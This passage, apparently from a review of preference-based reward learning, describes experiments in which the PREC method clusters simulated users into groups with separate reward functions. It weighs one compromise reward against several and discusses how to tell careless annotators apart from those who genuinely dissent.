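The experiments had 30 simulated users who gave different weights to three qualities. For Hopper and Walker, these were energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, and each user rated 50 segments. For Cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, they were stability, steady direction and closeness to a target speed, and each user rated 100. These users were more diverse than Xue and colleagues' simulated crowd, whose members all shared one reward. In the noisy versions, errors based on B-Pref's teachers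 altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

The researchers compared PREC with a single reward for everyone, a separate reward for each user, Xue and colleagues' method, and two methods that give a shared model a code for each user. They scored each user's satisfaction with the policy that served them, then calculated the average, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With no added label errors, PREC with three or five groups beat the other approaches on every task and measure, and this mostly held with noisy labels.

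The best number of reward functions depends on how many labels each person gives. On Hopper, with 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC clearly beat both a single shared reward and a separate reward for each user. With 500 labels per user, separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. The single reward served the least satisfied users well when labels were scarce, but became much worse for them between 100 and 500 labels per user. The additional data may have fitted it more closely to what most users wanted.

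Grouping still serves some people poorly. On Ant, average satisfaction across the PREC versions was 0.47, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%. The simulated users differed only in how they weighted three qualities, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people or robots.

### One compromise or several rewards

When labels are scarce, a single reward model has the advantage of training on all of them. In the Hopper experiment, 30 users supplied 1,500 labels in total. Dividing them would leave 500 for each of three equal groups, or 50 for each user. The less people disagree, the more wasteful this division is. A single policy is also the only option when one robot has to serve several people at once, and it can serve a new user without any labels from them.

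Having many rewards also means more testing. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could plausibly do this for five policies but hardly for one per patient.

However, a compromise can be worse for everyone than either behaviour people asked for. If half the users want an exoskeleton to support a quick step and half a slow one, an intermediate rhythm may suit nobody. A single reward also hides the decision about whose wishes count, because the result depends on how many annotators are in each group and which comparisons they are given. Separate rewards make that decision visible, so someone can choose, for example, to protect the worst-off users even if average satisfaction falls.

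Learning several reward functions seems well justified for personal devices with enough labels per user. For shared machines, it can still show where people's preferences conflict, but someone has to decide how to combine the rewards.

### Careless or dissenting?

Weighting annotators by reliability depends on knowing whether a disagreement is a mistake. Suppose two annotators each match the majority on 70% of pairs. One is careless and marks the wrong answer 30% of the time, while the other is careful but wants something different on 30% of pairs. A reliability score based on agreement with the majority is the same for both, but down-weighting is the right response only to the careless one.

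Repeating questions can reveal careless annotators, as discussed earlier. Comparing annotators with each other also helps distinguish carelessness from dissent. Two careless annotators who each err independently on 30% of pairs will agree with each other only 58% of the time, whereas two dissenters who want the same thing will agree on every pair. A reward model fitted to half of a dissenter's answers should also predict the other half better than the majority's reward does.

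These checks need identified annotators who have each labelled many examples, and pairs on which the groups differ. RGPO's lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few examples, so the scores are weak evidence of how careful those people were. If each person labels one pair anonymously, a 60:40 split looks the same whether everyone was unsure or two groups held firm, opposite views.

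A group of annotators who consistently disagree with the rest may have different values, or they may have misread the instructions in the same way. In either case, they will give stable answers and agree with one another, and a separate reward model will fit their labels. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to ask them why they chose as they did.
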